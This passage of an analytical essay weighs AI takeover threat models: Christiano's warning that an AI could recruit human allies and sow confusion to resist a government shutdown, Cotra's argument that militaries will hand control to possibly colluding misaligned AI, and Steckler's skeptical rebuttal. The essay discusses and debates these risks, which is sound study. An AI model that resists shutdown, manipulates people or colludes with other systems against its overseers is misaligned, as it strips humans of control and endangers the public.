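The route he described in Toronto relies on people too. An AI could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting aims against one another. Gibbs reports that if a government tried to shut it down, the AI could create so much confusion that ordinary people could not tell whether to blame the AI or a government or technology company abusing it. He thinks AI could become capable of this so soon because AI increasingly does the work of improving AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes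 him as calling this his main worry for the very short term.

Even on Denain and Rivière's optimistic figures, people would still be doing most of the world's physical work in November 2029. An AI that took over by then would almost certainly depend on them, unless it had invented something like molecular machines. Christiano's warning is about when machines could command people, so it is compatible with Lee's long forecast for when robots could replace them. But if Lee is right, the warning depends on whether an AI could hold on to power over workers who might stop cooperating. Confusion might keep it in power for a few weeks, but to stay in control for years it would need something more lasting, such as loyal guards or a population that preferred its rule.

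Christiano's advice differs from Lee's as well. He wants AI developers to stop improving their training methods until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which might take six to twelve months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Otherwise, he argues, a rival could steal the methods and race ahead if the developers later slowed down for safety. Keeping people in charge of power stations would not solve that problem, but a government could do both.

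### Giving control away

An AI would not need to seize weapons and factories if people handed them over. In Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, Cotra argues that countries will be under pressure to do this because they will need AI to defend themselves against other countries' AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. She expects every military to eventually depend on it entirely. If the systems on both sides were misaligned, they might cooperate against the people they were supposed to protect. In the summary of AI 2027, the AI easily gets itself widely used because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways".

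Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that armed forces would hand over so much. He used to command a US Army company with about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He writes that AI agents could disable almost none of it, even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid. Most military equipment is offline and under guard, and needs people to operate it. Even today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and need someone to launch them. The armed forces also change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

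This is good evidence against a sudden seizure of existing weapons, but weaker evidence about a long arms race. The same army gave up nearly all its horse cavalry within a few years of entering the Second World War, and Ukraine went from hobby drones to millions of military ones in about three years. Offline helicopters still need fuel, spare parts and orders, which armies increasingly manage with networked software.

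Steckler accepts that an AI could overcome any single obstacle, and bases his case on how unlikely it is to overcome them all. A plan with three steps, each with even odds of success, works only one time in eight. But he also lists three routes to military power: taking over existing weapons, building new ones, and persuading or frightening commanders into standing down. If each route had a one in eight chance and they were independent, at least one would work about a third of the time. The true figure would be lower, because many of the same obstacles block all three.

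Competition makes Lee's advice harder to follow in some areas than in others. Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons puts a country at little disadvantage, and its rivals have the same interest in avoiding an accident. Keeping them in charge of factories is harder, because a company that insisted on human managers might lose business to one that did not. Drones may be the hardest case, since a human pilot normally needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Both sides in the Ukraine war have therefore fitted some drones with software that steers the last part of the flight without a pilot. They have also flown thousands of drones on long fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed and leave a person in control.
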